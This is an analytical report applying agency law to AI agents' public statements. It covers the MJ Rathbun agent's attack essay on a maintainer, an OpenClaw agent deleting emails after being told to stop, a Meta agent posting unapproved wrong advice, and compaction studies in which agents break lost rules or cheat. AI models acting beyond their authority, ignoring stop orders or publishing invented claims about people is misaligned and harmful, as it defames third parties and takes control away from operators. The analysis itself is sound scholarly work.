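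**A post criticising the project's policy** is a closer case. The agent was told to blog about what it was working on, and the policy was why that work was rejected. A post that reported the fix but not the rejection would have misled the operator, who relied on the blog to follow the agent's work. The instruction to "document engagement on GitHub" also supports covering the rejection, because a maintainer closing a pull request is a kind of engagement. The soul file told the agent to "Have strong opinions" and "Commit to a take," so the operator had reason to expect opinions on the blog. Criticism of a project's rules is also ordinary among people who write about programming.

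On the other side, an agent can record that a rejection happened and why without taking a position on whether the policy is right. Whether volunteers should have to review machine-written code was already contentious, and the operator had expressed no view on it to the agent. Barrett's warning applies here, because campaigning over AI contributions could fit within "blog about what you're working on" without being part of the job. The lines about strong opinions are advice on style and don't specify what the opinions should be about. A public dispute could also have made the agent's main job harder, since it needed maintainers to accept its code.

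The instructions are best read as covering a post that criticised the policy as it had affected this piece of work. The agent could have written that the project closed a working improvement without a technical review, that it thought this was a mistake, and that maintainers should judge code on its merits. Such a post stays close to the work and risks little for the operator beyond some annoyance. The agent has less authority to post about subjects further from its own code. Its plans to build a case for AI contributors' rights, and perhaps to appeal to the other maintainers, amount to a campaign, which needs more authority than an instruction to keep a work log provides, even if the log can include opinions.

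There is also a case that the instructions authorised the attack on a named maintainer. The full soul file, which The Shamblog reproduces, contains "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and "Push back when necessary", and a human had just turned the agent away because it was an AI. "Call things out" and "no sugarcoating" seem to encourage bluntness about people as well as code. The line "Everything else is fair game" follows two prohibitions. The operator had also told the agent in several messages to answer for itself. Shambaugh himself finds it easy to see how an agent with these instructions came to write the attack. One might argue that principals who choose combative words should not later ask for a gentle reading of them.

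But most of these lines give less support when read in full. "Call things out" continues "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so," so it is about pointing out the user's own mistakes. "Don't stand down" depends on a condition, "If you're right", which makes sense for a claim about memory layout but much less for a guess about a stranger's state of mind. In the attack, as quoted by Cyber Magazine (2026), the agent imagined Shambaugh asking himself, "If an AI can do this, what’s my value?" It had no evidence that he had ever thought this. The free-speech line refers to the First Amendment, which restrains governments, and an agent can support everyone's right to speak while being careful about what it says on someone else's behalf.

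"Everything else is fair game" doesn't authorise the essay either, because in the file itComes after the rule "Don't be an asshole", under the heading "The Only Real Rule". "Everything else" therefore covers only what that rule allows, and the rule excludes an essay that calls a volunteer insecure for enforcing his project's policy. The same file recommends "Charm over cruelty" and makes brevity mandatory.

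The agent's objectives and the likely consequences both suggest that the attack on Shambaugh was unauthorised. MJ Rathbun could have reported the bug fix, the rejection and its disagreement without discussing Shambaugh's psychology, so the attack was neither necessary nor incidental to its work. The attack was also the statement most likely to harm the operator. Shambaugh found invented details in it, which could support a defamation claim, and a maintainer who has read such a post has good reason to refuse its author's next pull request. A careful reader of all the instructions would have concluded that the operator did not want the attack published, so by this standard it was outside the agent's authority.

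Some doubt remains, mostly about the facts. The operator may have shown the agent in earlier messages that they enjoyed a fight. That would count in favour of authority, because the agent would have known what the operator meant, though past approval raises separate questions, discussed later. If the operator hoped for drama but never conveyed it, that hope doesn't affect authority, however badly it reflects on them. Shambaugh thinks the attack may have been a predictable result of the file. If it was, that is a reason to call the operator careless, but it doesn't show that they authorised the attack, because people can foresee results they don't want.

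*Two Hours of War* contains examples of most of these kinds of statement, from notes on memory layout to a closing charge that the maintainer was protecting his ego. An instruction that authorises the notes does not also authorise the charge just because both are in the same post. An agent that asks only whether it may publish the post as a whole will miss this, so it will do better to check the draft claim by claim.

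### What "respond how you want" delegates

The obvious objection is that this interpretation is irrelevant, because the operator told the agent "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". On this argument, the operator left the judgement to the agent, so the agent's own view of what to publish was the only standard, and whatever it chose was authorised because it chose it.

The operator's wording covers replies, but not a separate essay about someone who commented, even if the comment prompted it. "How you want" is about how the agent responds to something. The operator wrote "you respond, dont ask me" in answer to reports of comments and mentions, so its natural meaning is that the agent should deal with its own correspondence. The agent may choose the wording, tone and length of a reply, and whether to reply at all, without bringing every routine comment back to the operator.

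Courts have read even much broader language in context. In *Harrison v. Farmington Operations* (Hanisee, 2020), an unpublished New Mexico decision, another daughter had signed an arbitration agreement with a nursing home. She held a power of attorney letting her act for her mother "in any way which I myself could do" with respect to all matters, and the home argued that this included arbitration. But the document's heading limited it to financial and healthcare decisions, and below the quoted phrase was a list of eighteen kinds of authority for the mother to select. The mother had ticked twelve and left "claims and litigation" blank. The court declined to read the general words as granting authority she had left out.

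The grant in Barron was unlimited only within one task, completing the admission paperwork, which included the arbitration agreement. It would not have let the agent write to the local newspaper about the admissions clerk. Barron therefore gives little support to a broad reading of the instructions from MJ Rathbun's operator, even though the operator ticked no boxes and Hanisee distinguished Barron because its grant had no limits. The operator's file also did contain a limit, described there as the only real rule.

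The duty of loyalty in agency law also limits an agent's discretion. An agent has a duty not to use the principal's property for its own purposes or someone else's. The principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach this duty, but under section 8.06 of the Restatement the consent must concern a specific act, or acts of a specified type that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. "Respond how you want" specifies no act or type of act, so a human employee who received that message could not treat it as permission to use the company blog for a personal cause. An AI agent may have no purposes of its own in the legal sense, but it can pursue an aim that its principal never gave it, so the same limit makes sense for it.

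The operator's light supervision doesn't widen the agent's authority either. Bea's dissent in the Bonds case relied on the Restatement for the point that a principal who doesn't exercise control still has the right to it. An operator who answers in five words is still the person whose wishes count. Such short answers give the agent less evidence of those wishes, so it should be slower to conclude that the operator wants something unusual.

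A principal can delegate much more than MJ Rathbun's operator did. Someone who told an agent to review restaurants as harshly as it likes, naming the chefs, would authorise harsh reviews of named chefs. An operator who told an agent to attack by name anyone who rejected its code would clearly want those attacks, although the agent would have no duty to publish a libel. In both cases, the principal has specified the kind of statement they are prepared to accept. Rathbun's operator specified bug fixes, replies and a record of work on GitHub.

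## How an instruction loses force over time

An instruction that covers a post when the principal gives it may no longer cover the same post two months later. Agency law tests actual authority at the time the agent acts. Section 2.02, as Open Casebook quotes it, refers to the agent's understanding of its principal's wishes "when the agent determines how to act". If an agent writes a post in March and schedules it for May, it makes sense to treat publication rather than scheduling as the act, because the agent can usually cancel the post until then. The agent therefore needs authority for the post in May.

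### Present wishes and earlier ones

A principal can withdraw authority by telling the agent, and under section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the withdrawal takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Under section 3.09, even if the principal has said nothing, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to the act. Section 3.06 lists both among the ways authority can end, along with events such as the principal's death, which ends authority only when the agent has notice of the death.

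DeMott explains that the law does not let a principal's earlier preferences override the current ones. Under Section 3.10, a principal can revoke authority even after promising not to, with narrow exceptions such as a power that secures a debt. Suppose an operator, worried about losing their nerve, tells an agent to keep posting through a controversy and ignore any later order to stop. If the operator orders it to stop the next day, the agent must stop.

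The idea that events can end authority is old. In *Kip v. Howes* (Superior Court of New York City, 1869), Morse & Co. had authorised a broker called Anderson to repay a $30,000 loan and collect the securities they had pledged for it. The lenders refused the money, claiming that Morse & Co. also owed them for a stock transaction. Anderson had no power to settle that claim, so his authority had become useless, and the court presumed that a principal would not continue a useless authority. The lenders could treat him as authorised only until the news would reasonably have reached Morse & Co. The court allowed no more than a day for this, because everyone worked in the same part of the city.

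The court was deciding what the lenders could assume, but section 3.09 is stricter for the agent. The test is whether the principal would still assent knowing the news, even if the principal has not heard it yet. If customers tell an agent that a product is catching fire before they tell the company, the agent should stop promoting it at once and pass the reports on.

Time alone can also end authority. Under section 105 of the Restatement (Second), authority with no stated limit lasts for a reasonable time, which depends on the nature of the act, the formality of the authorisation and how likely the principal's purposes are to change. In *Beaucar v. Bristol Federal Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1969), the Connecticut Court of Appeals applied this to a power of attorney that an 84-year-old man had signed in hospital. His niece first tried to withdraw his savings with it nine months later. The court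 ruled against his estate mainly because he had been too confused to grant the power, but it also accepted that the delay would have ended a valid one. The Restatement (Third) has no separate black-letter rule on lapse of time, though a long silence is surely one of the circumstances an agent should consider under section 3.09.

By these factors, an instruction to write about one bug fix loses its force within weeks. "Blog frequently" calls for repeated posts and could reasonably last as long as the work does. But MJ Rathbun's operator gave that instruction informally, as part of an experiment, and people who run experiments often change their minds.

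Principals also don't want to keep repeating themselves. MJ Rathbun's operator, who wanted fewer messages, would have gained nothing from an agent that asked every morning whether to continue. According to USLegal's *Duration and Termination of Agency*, courts presume that an agency continues until there is evidence that it has ended, although the presumption can lapse after enough time. An agent therefore needs some reason to doubt a standing instruction, such as an event, a new message or a long silence. An agent that kept deciding its principal must have changed their mind would be putting its own preferences first.

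### Instructions that drop out of view

AI agents lose instructions in a way that employees don't. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task approaches that limit, the software compacts the text: it has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original and continues from the summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent no longer has it, even though the principal never withdrew it.

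In February 2026, compaction probably caused an OpenClaw agent to lose an instruction from Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta. In posts that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue wrote that she had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot shows that she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but the agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. According to Yue, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. Goldman (2026) reports in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

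Yue's account is the only direct evidence of the cause, and she was not certain what the cause was. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but may have missed something. How much mail the agent deleted is also unclear. Goldman reports that it deleted her entire inbox, but a command in the screenshot targeted older mail and excluded a list of messages to keep.

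*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) recreated the incident with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not approve any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so forgetting was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

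An agent does not gain authority when its software summarises away an instruction. The standard of conduct set out earlier depends on what a careful reader of the whole message history, including the summarised messages, would conclude. Otherwise, an agent could gain permission to delete emails by reading so many that the instruction restricting deletion was lost. Yue's orders to stop would also have ended any authority the agent had, though it is unclear whether the model read them while its commands were running.

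Other tests suggest that the loss is common. Wang and colleagues planted instructions in long conversations and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Most of the summarising models were open-weight, and GPT-5.4-mini's results ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the kind of conversation and the prompt.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on programming tasks that last for hours. One set of tasks came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, because each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out an average of 0.51 rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.73.

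Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Summaries lost 6% of the requests for features, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This imbalance is dangerous for an agent that speaks in public. If an operator types "blog about your work, but don't write about individual people", a summary is more likely to keep the first half than the second. If the second half is lost, the agent keeps publishing with apparently wider permission than the operator gave.

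Agents do not always break a rule that has gone missing, and in Salle and colleagues' runs the cheating began before the first compaction. Chen (2026) measured behaviour more directly in *Governance Decay*, giving seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. None broke the rule while it was fully visible, but after compaction they broke it 30% of the time. Chen used very short summaries, and two of the models still broke the rules in 4% of trials or fewer. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found no violations when summaries kept the limits and a violation rate of 87% when they omitted them, though it tested four areas where violations were especially likely.

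In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as which channel to use for status reports, but by only 6 points for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as wiping a live database. Most instructions about public statements are company-specific, and general training doesn't teach a model to avoid mentioning a particular client.

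A long input can weaken an instruction even without compaction. Salle and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Hong, Troynikov and Huber that models do worse as their input grows, even when the relevant information is still in it.

### Instructions that outlast their purpose

Instructions can also last too long. When the operator advised MJ Rathbun to be more professional, the agent had notice that its principal now wanted a milder manner, and it should have followed this newer message over any older line that conflicted with it. But OpenClaw reloads the soul file, including the line "Don't stand down", at each session, whereas the newer message would last only if the agent wrote it down.

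*TRACE* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' memories, distinguishes between explicit invalidation, such as a revocation or an end date, and implicit invalidation, where something the memory depends on changes. This closely parallels the difference between sections 3.10 and 3.09. Software can handle explicit invalidation fairly easily if it checks for it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies agents that inherit one-line memories drawn from older records. When a newer record replaces an old one, the memory stays the same, so the agent discovers the correction only if it checks the source.

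Implicit changes are harder to catch. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave models long conversation histories in which a later remark made an earlier one out of date without mentioning it. In one example, a user who cycles to work says months later that they have broken a leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time overall, and GPT-5.4 only 15.7%. Gemini usually noticed the change when asked directly whether the old fact still held. It did much worse when the question assumed the old fact was still true, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. On those questions, it scored 30% when the later remark concerned the same fact and 14% when the remark concerned a related one. Newer models may do better.

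Old approvals can persist in the same way. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) studies stored permissions that a user once legitimately gave and that still affect whether the agent asks for confirmation of later acts.

An agent that can edit its own files can also change its instructions. According to 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, Yue's agent edited its own memory file after the deletions. A note saved there can survive compaction and may prevent a repeat, but weeks later the agent could mistake its own guess for an instruction. Recording who wrote each line, and when, would prevent this.

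Replacing an AI agent's underlying model can also change how it carries out a standing instruction. When a human agent dies, their authority ends and a successor needs their own. An operator who moves an AI agent to a new model presumably wants its instructions to continue, since the files, accounts and schedule stay in place. But the new model may interpret the same words differently, and it won't have context from unsaved conversations, such as the fact that "post it" meant "save a draft".

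A change of model can also affect which instructions survive compaction. When Chen had different models write the summaries, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials after reading its own summary and in 53% after reading one by DeepSeek's model. Both effects may have altered MJ Rathbun's instructions, since it ran on more than one model.

### A product recall, day by day

Suppose a company that makes kitchen appliances tells its agent on day 0 to post news about its products twice a week. On day 50 the agent schedules a post for day 61 promoting a kettle. On day 60 the company recalls the kettle because it can catch fire.

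On day 0, the agent should infer that the company wants ordinary product news to continue without further orders. Nothing in the next seven weeks gives it a reason to doubt this. The agent also has the authority to schedule the kettle post, but it should treat the post as provisional and note that the post assumes the kettle is on sale and safe to use.

Once the agent has notice of the recall on day 60, it should conclude that the company no longer wants anyone to promote the kettle, and cancel the post. Section 3.09 covers this change, so the company doesn't need to revoke anything. Posts about toasters are less clear, because the instruction still supports them but a cheerful advertisement could look callous on the day customers learn that their kettles may cause house fires. The agent would be wise to hold its routine posts until it hears from the company.

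The agent should not write its own announcement of a recall, even though a recall is literally product news. Statements about a defect can have serious legal consequences, and an instruction given in ordinary times only weakly supports making them. Linking to the company's published notice without comment is easier to justify.

If the agent has not cancelled the post, the scheduler wakes it on day 61 with a job such as "publish the kettle promotion". The wording presupposes that the kettle is still on sale, much like the questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro handled worst. The agent should therefore check for changes before posting, starting with recent messages from the company and the company's news page. If it finds the recall, it has no authority to publish, despite the scheduled job. If a reasonable check finds nothing because the company has told no one, the agent still has actual authority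 and the post is authorised. An agent that could have found a public recall notice but never looked has a much weaker claim to authority, because section 3.09 depends on what the agent *should* conclude.

The agent should not resume promoting the kettle just because a few quiet weeks have passed. In Kip, the Superior Court of New York City accepted that a principal's later acts can renew an authority that circumstances have ended, but it required those acts to be reasonably clear. One of the lenders had told Morse that he wanted the loan closed up, and Morse's answer that he would "see to it" did not restore Anderson's authority. A message from the company that the repaired kettle is on sale again would be clear enough.

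### Limiting an instruction's life

Principals can reduce these problems by deciding in advance when an instruction ends.

| Limit | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "Post product news until 30 June." | Useful posts stop on 30 June, while a recall in May leaves the instruction formally in force. |
| Event | "Stop if we recall anything." | The principal has to foresee the event, and the agent has to notice it. |
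| Number of posts | "Publish ten posts, then stop." | The agent may use them up in a week, or publish the tenth long after it has gone stale. |
| Periodic renewal | "Ask me every month whether to continue." | The principal has to answer, and may start approving without thinking. |

The law has long allowed an agent's authority to end on a set date or when circumstances change. Chest of Books' *Termination Of Agency*, an old legal treatise, describes an agency for selling machines that expired on 1 October 1867, and a power of attorney that lasted only while the principal was out of the state. If both sides carry on after a fixed term, however, courts may presume that they have renewed it for a similar period, as USLegal explains. That presumption suits two people who deal with each other regularly, but it suits an AI agent badly because the principal may not have noticed that the agent is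 still posting.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as work proceeds. It observes that an access credential can remain valid after the task is complete, so an expiry date alone is not enough. It suggests further controls, including limits on use, revocation triggered by events and checkpoints for renewal. It warns that asking for renewal too often causes fatigue, while asking too rarely leaves stale authority in place. For the appliance company, an automatic pause after any recall and a renewal every three months would take little effort. An experimental agent with a combative soul file needs much more frequent renewal because its operator's purposes are more likely to change.

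None of these limits works if compaction removes it. In Chen's tests, compaction did not weaken a rule in the system message, which the software preserved, but violations rose by 50 points when the user had typed the same rule. Reinserting the rules after every compaction reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens, a few dozen words. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy the user's instructions into a separate list, which kept over 90% of them.

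But a list that preserves every instruction also preserves the expired ones. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure that adds instructions to the list without removing any, so each entry would need its end date or condition stored beside it. It is safer to put end dates on permissions and to keep restrictions in force until the principal lifts them. If permission to post lapses by mistake, the company misses a post, but if a ban on discussing a lawsuit lapses by mistake, the agent may publish something that nobody can take back.

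## When the audience may treat a statement as the principal's

Suppose the appliance company's agent has seen the recall but still publishes the kettle promotion on day 61. The agent has no actual authority to publish it, but a customer who reads the post on the company's official account doesn't know the agent's instructions and may well buy the kettle. Apparent authority exists to protect people like her. It depends on what she could reasonably believe, so the company's private dealings with its agent matter only if she knows about them.

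### How apparent authority arises

Sections 2.03 and 3.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement require a manifestation by the principal that someone has authority to act for it. A third party must reasonably believe that the person has this authority, and the belief must be traceable to the manifestation. In the kettle example, the company gave its agent access to the official account, and the customer believed the post was the company's because it appeared there.

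H2O's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a teaching text, illustrates the rule with a petrol station. The owner, Richard, allows his employee Paul to sell petrol but not air fresheners. Richard tells a customer, "Paul can help you with anything you need." If she then agrees to buy two air fresheners from Paul, Richard probably has to honour the sale, but he probably doesn't if she agrees to buy the whole station, because it isn't reasonable to think that a shop attendant can sell the land.

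In the same text, a man called Jake orders the station's uniform online and wears it into the shop. A customer could reasonably take him for staff, but Jake cannot bind Richard, because Richard did nothing to cause the mistake. For the same reason, a fake support bot that copies a company's logo cannot bind the company.

An agent therefore can't give itself apparent authority by claiming to have it. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency* (2025), a model jury instruction, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". New York Appellate Digest's *DEFENDANT CORPORATION IN THIS FORECLOSURE ACTION RAISED A QUESTION OF FACT* (2026) summarises a foreclosure case in which a New York appeals court applied a similar rule. A man had signed loan documents on a corporation's behalf, and the court held that the lender could not simply take his word that he had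 authority to do so, but had to make a reasonable inquiry. In New Jersey Courts' *Justin Gayles et al. v. Sky Zone*, a trampoline park wanted to enforce a waiver that someone else had signed on behalf of an injured child's parent. The court refused to hold, on the evidence so far, that the park could rely on apparent authority.

An AI agent does not gain authority by writing "I am authorised to speak for this company". It can reduce its apparent authority by writing "my operator has not read this", because readers then have less reason to think that the operator endorses the post.

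Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. If a company privately orders its agent to stop granting refunds, it may still have to honour a refund the agent promises to a customer it has refunded before. Watts (2018) argues that telling third parties is the ideal way to end apparent authority, but not the only one. For example, a customer who has seen the kettle recall on the evening news can't reasonably treat the next day's promotion as the company's statement.

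Estoppel is a related rule for people who made no manifestation. Under section 2.05, such a person may be liable to someone who loses out by acting on a mistaken belief that a transaction was on that person's account. The person must have caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. For example, a company could be liable if it discovers a fake support bot taking orders in its name and does nothing, even though it had no involvement with the bot.

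Lawyers have long disputed whether apparent authority is a kind of estoppel. Barnes and Oldham, in *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority*, argue from the history of English law that it is a true form of authority, which grew out of the practice of judging people's intentions by how they reasonably appear. The distinction matters to a reader who has believed an announcement but not yet acted on it. The Restatement's definition of apparent authority does not require her to have lost anything, but estoppel and the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction do.

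### A letter on the society's stationery

Most of these examples are about sales and contracts, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) is about a statement. The society, known as ASME, publishes engineering codes, and 46 states had adopted its code for boilers. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel, a newer competitor, sold a version with a time delay and won over an important customer.

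One of McDonnell & Miller's vice presidents was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied. ASME referred the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply. He treated it as an "unofficial communication", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking its accuracy and sent it out on the society's stationery. The reply in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers.

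Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law. ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had ratified its agents' actions or if they had acted to benefit it. The Court held that apparent authority was enough. An agent who appears to speak for an organisation lends the organisation's reputation to the statement, and this letter would have done little harm without ASME's name on it. The Court also thought that a ratification rule would encourage ASME "to do as little as possible to oversee its agents", because it could avoid liability by not knowing what they did. Such a rule could likewise encourage operators not to read what their AI agents post.

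Three justices dissented, and the holding concerns only antitrust law. But the Court based it on general agency rules, under which a principal is liable for defamation if the agent was apparently authorised to make the statement. The same applies to misrepresentations that cost a third party money.

Section 7.08 of the Restatement (Third) now covers such cases. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025) explains that a principal is liable when an agent uses apparent authority to commit or conceal a tort. If a bicycle seller tells customers that an assistant will help them, and the assistant lies about what the bicycle is made of, the seller is liable for the fraud even though the seller did nothing wrong.

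This rule is hard to apply to software because it makes the principal liable for a tort the agent committed, and software has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it can't commit one. A court could ask whether the same words would have been a tort if a human agent had written them. Or it could ignore agency law and look at what the company itself did wrong, as a Canadian tribunal did in a case about an airline's chatbot.

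### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The reply linked to the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

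In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed the duty because Moffatt was a customer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because Air Canada could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, which in effect gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had described.

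Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website, like any other page, so its authority was never an issue. His decision therefore supports holding companies liable for careless automated statements, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can bind a company through apparent authority. On his reasoning, an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won, whereas testing would be no defence to a claim based on apparent authority.

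The decision is also a modest precedent. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. Hedley (2024), in a message to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

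### What gives an agent its principal's voice

Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that courts should go further than Rivers did and apply apparent authority to customer-service chatbots. A business gives its chatbot a branded interface and an official role, and customers cannot tell which of its promises the business has approved. The business can test and monitor the chatbot, so it should bear the cost of mistakes.

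The article begins with a story from social media that shows a reasonable limit to the argument. A customer of a small British shop reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer a discount and then raise it to 80%, and the chatbot produced a coupon code. The shop's checkout rejected the code, but the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds anyway and typed the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The shop had put the chatbot forward as its representative, but someone who has argued with it for an hour and then seen the code fail has good reason to doubt that the shop agreed to the price.

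A sign of an AI agent's authority should count for more when the principal controls it. Readers of a company's official account can infer that the company gave the agent access, since outsiders can't normally post there. The same goes for an email from the company's domain or a message in a chat window on its website. A signature such as "on behalf of the management" is much weaker evidence, because anyone can type it. It is stronger if the company set it up, much as ASME supplied its own stationery.

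The setting also limits what a reader can reasonably believe. A shop's support account can plausibly explain the shop's returns policy, but nobody should rely on it for news of an upcoming merger with a competitor. An informal remark can still carry a lot of weight if it is about a subject the account normally handles.

An agent deciding what to publish can use these signs to predict how readers will interpret its statements. If it posts from the official account, it should expect readers to take its opinion of a rival's kettle as the company's. If its instructions don't settle a customer's question, it can link to the published policy instead of making a promise. It should not conclude that a statement is acceptable because readers will believe it, since apparent authority protects the audience and gives the agent no new permission.

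### What a label changes

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on a company forum. According to The Information, which first reported the incident, the agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that for nearly two hours, systems holding sensitive company and user data were open to employees who weren't authorised to see the data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said nobody had misused any user data.

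The forum was internal, but the answer was still a public statement as this report uses the term, because it went to people other than the engineer who had asked for the analysis. On the reported facts, posting it was also outside the agent's authority, because a request to analyse a question doesn't ordinarily include permission to share the answer with others.

Meta's reply focused on the person who followed the advice. A spokesperson told The Verge that the employee knew they were dealing with a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread (quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, 2026). The spokesperson added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or done other checks. Futurism described this as shifting the blame to human error.

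Meta has a point about accuracy. Someone who knows that a machine wrote an answer has a reason to test it before changing who can see sensitive data, and an engineer is better equipped to do that than an airline passenger is to check a chatbot's answer. But readers couldn't tell from the label whether the engineer had approved the answer. People often draft a reply with AI, then check it and post it themselves, and "AI-generated" would accurately describe those replies too. A reader could easily have assumed that a colleague had read the answer first. The label "Posted automatically; no one has checked this" would have been more useful.

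A label can also affect apparent authority if it states the limits of the assistant's authority. "This assistant cannot promise refunds" comes from the company and contradicts what a customer would have to believe in order to rely on such a promise. But the label has to be visible and consistent with what else the company tells people. Hinojosa objects that boilerplate disclaimers would let businesses invite customers to trust a chatbot and then refuse to stand behind it. That seems right for small print under a chat window headed "Ask our refunds expert". ASME's letter was also "unofficial", but customers still took it seriously and the Supreme Court held the society liable.

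Labels give less protection to the people a statement is about. Readers knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent, and some still took its side against Shambaugh.

### Defamation suits over AI output

Several people and businesses have sued over false statements that AI systems made about them. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports at least six such suits in the United States in two years. It is still unclear how much a disclaimer protects the company behind the system.

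Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, all of which he says were invented. They included claims that he had a criminal record and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. Google argued that no reasonable person would rely on its AI's output, given the warnings it shows to users. It cited *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court had ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. In July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss Starbuck's case (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had evidence of exactly which disclaimers the user had seen, while she had none, and she left the question until the parties have gathered evidence.

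Her ruling means only that Starbuck may continue. Delaware courts ask at this stage whether a claim could possibly succeed, and Google had assumed for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory. Claims Journal (2026) observed that she had put off the new issues.

Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. When the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must show that the individuals responsible for the publication had this state of mind. This could be very difficult when an agent published the post under a standing instruction, because it may never have been seen by a human. Starbuck answers that he had complained to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. An operator who ignores complaints about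 an agent may similarly find it harder to plead ignorance of what the agent publishes next.

Private individuals and businesses generally have an easier task because they don't have to prove actual malice. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 because AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, had claimed that the state attorney general was suing it. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts without ruling on the merits.

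The musician Ashley MacIsaac filed a similar claim in Ontario in February 2026. According to TechHelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, he alleges that an AI Overview confused him with a sex offender who shares his surname, and that a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts as a result. No court had yet tested his allegations.

A German court has gone further, ruling that Google was directly responsible for what its AI Overview said about two publishers. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to searches for them, and the AI Overview then stated that they were known for dubious business practices. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* explains that the system had confused them with other companies. The Munich Regional Court also issued a temporary injunction, the University of Technology Sydney reported in July (UTS, 2026). According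 to Security Management, the court found that such statements have no free speech protection because an algorithm produces them, and Google said it would appeal. The ruling is preliminary and rests on German law.

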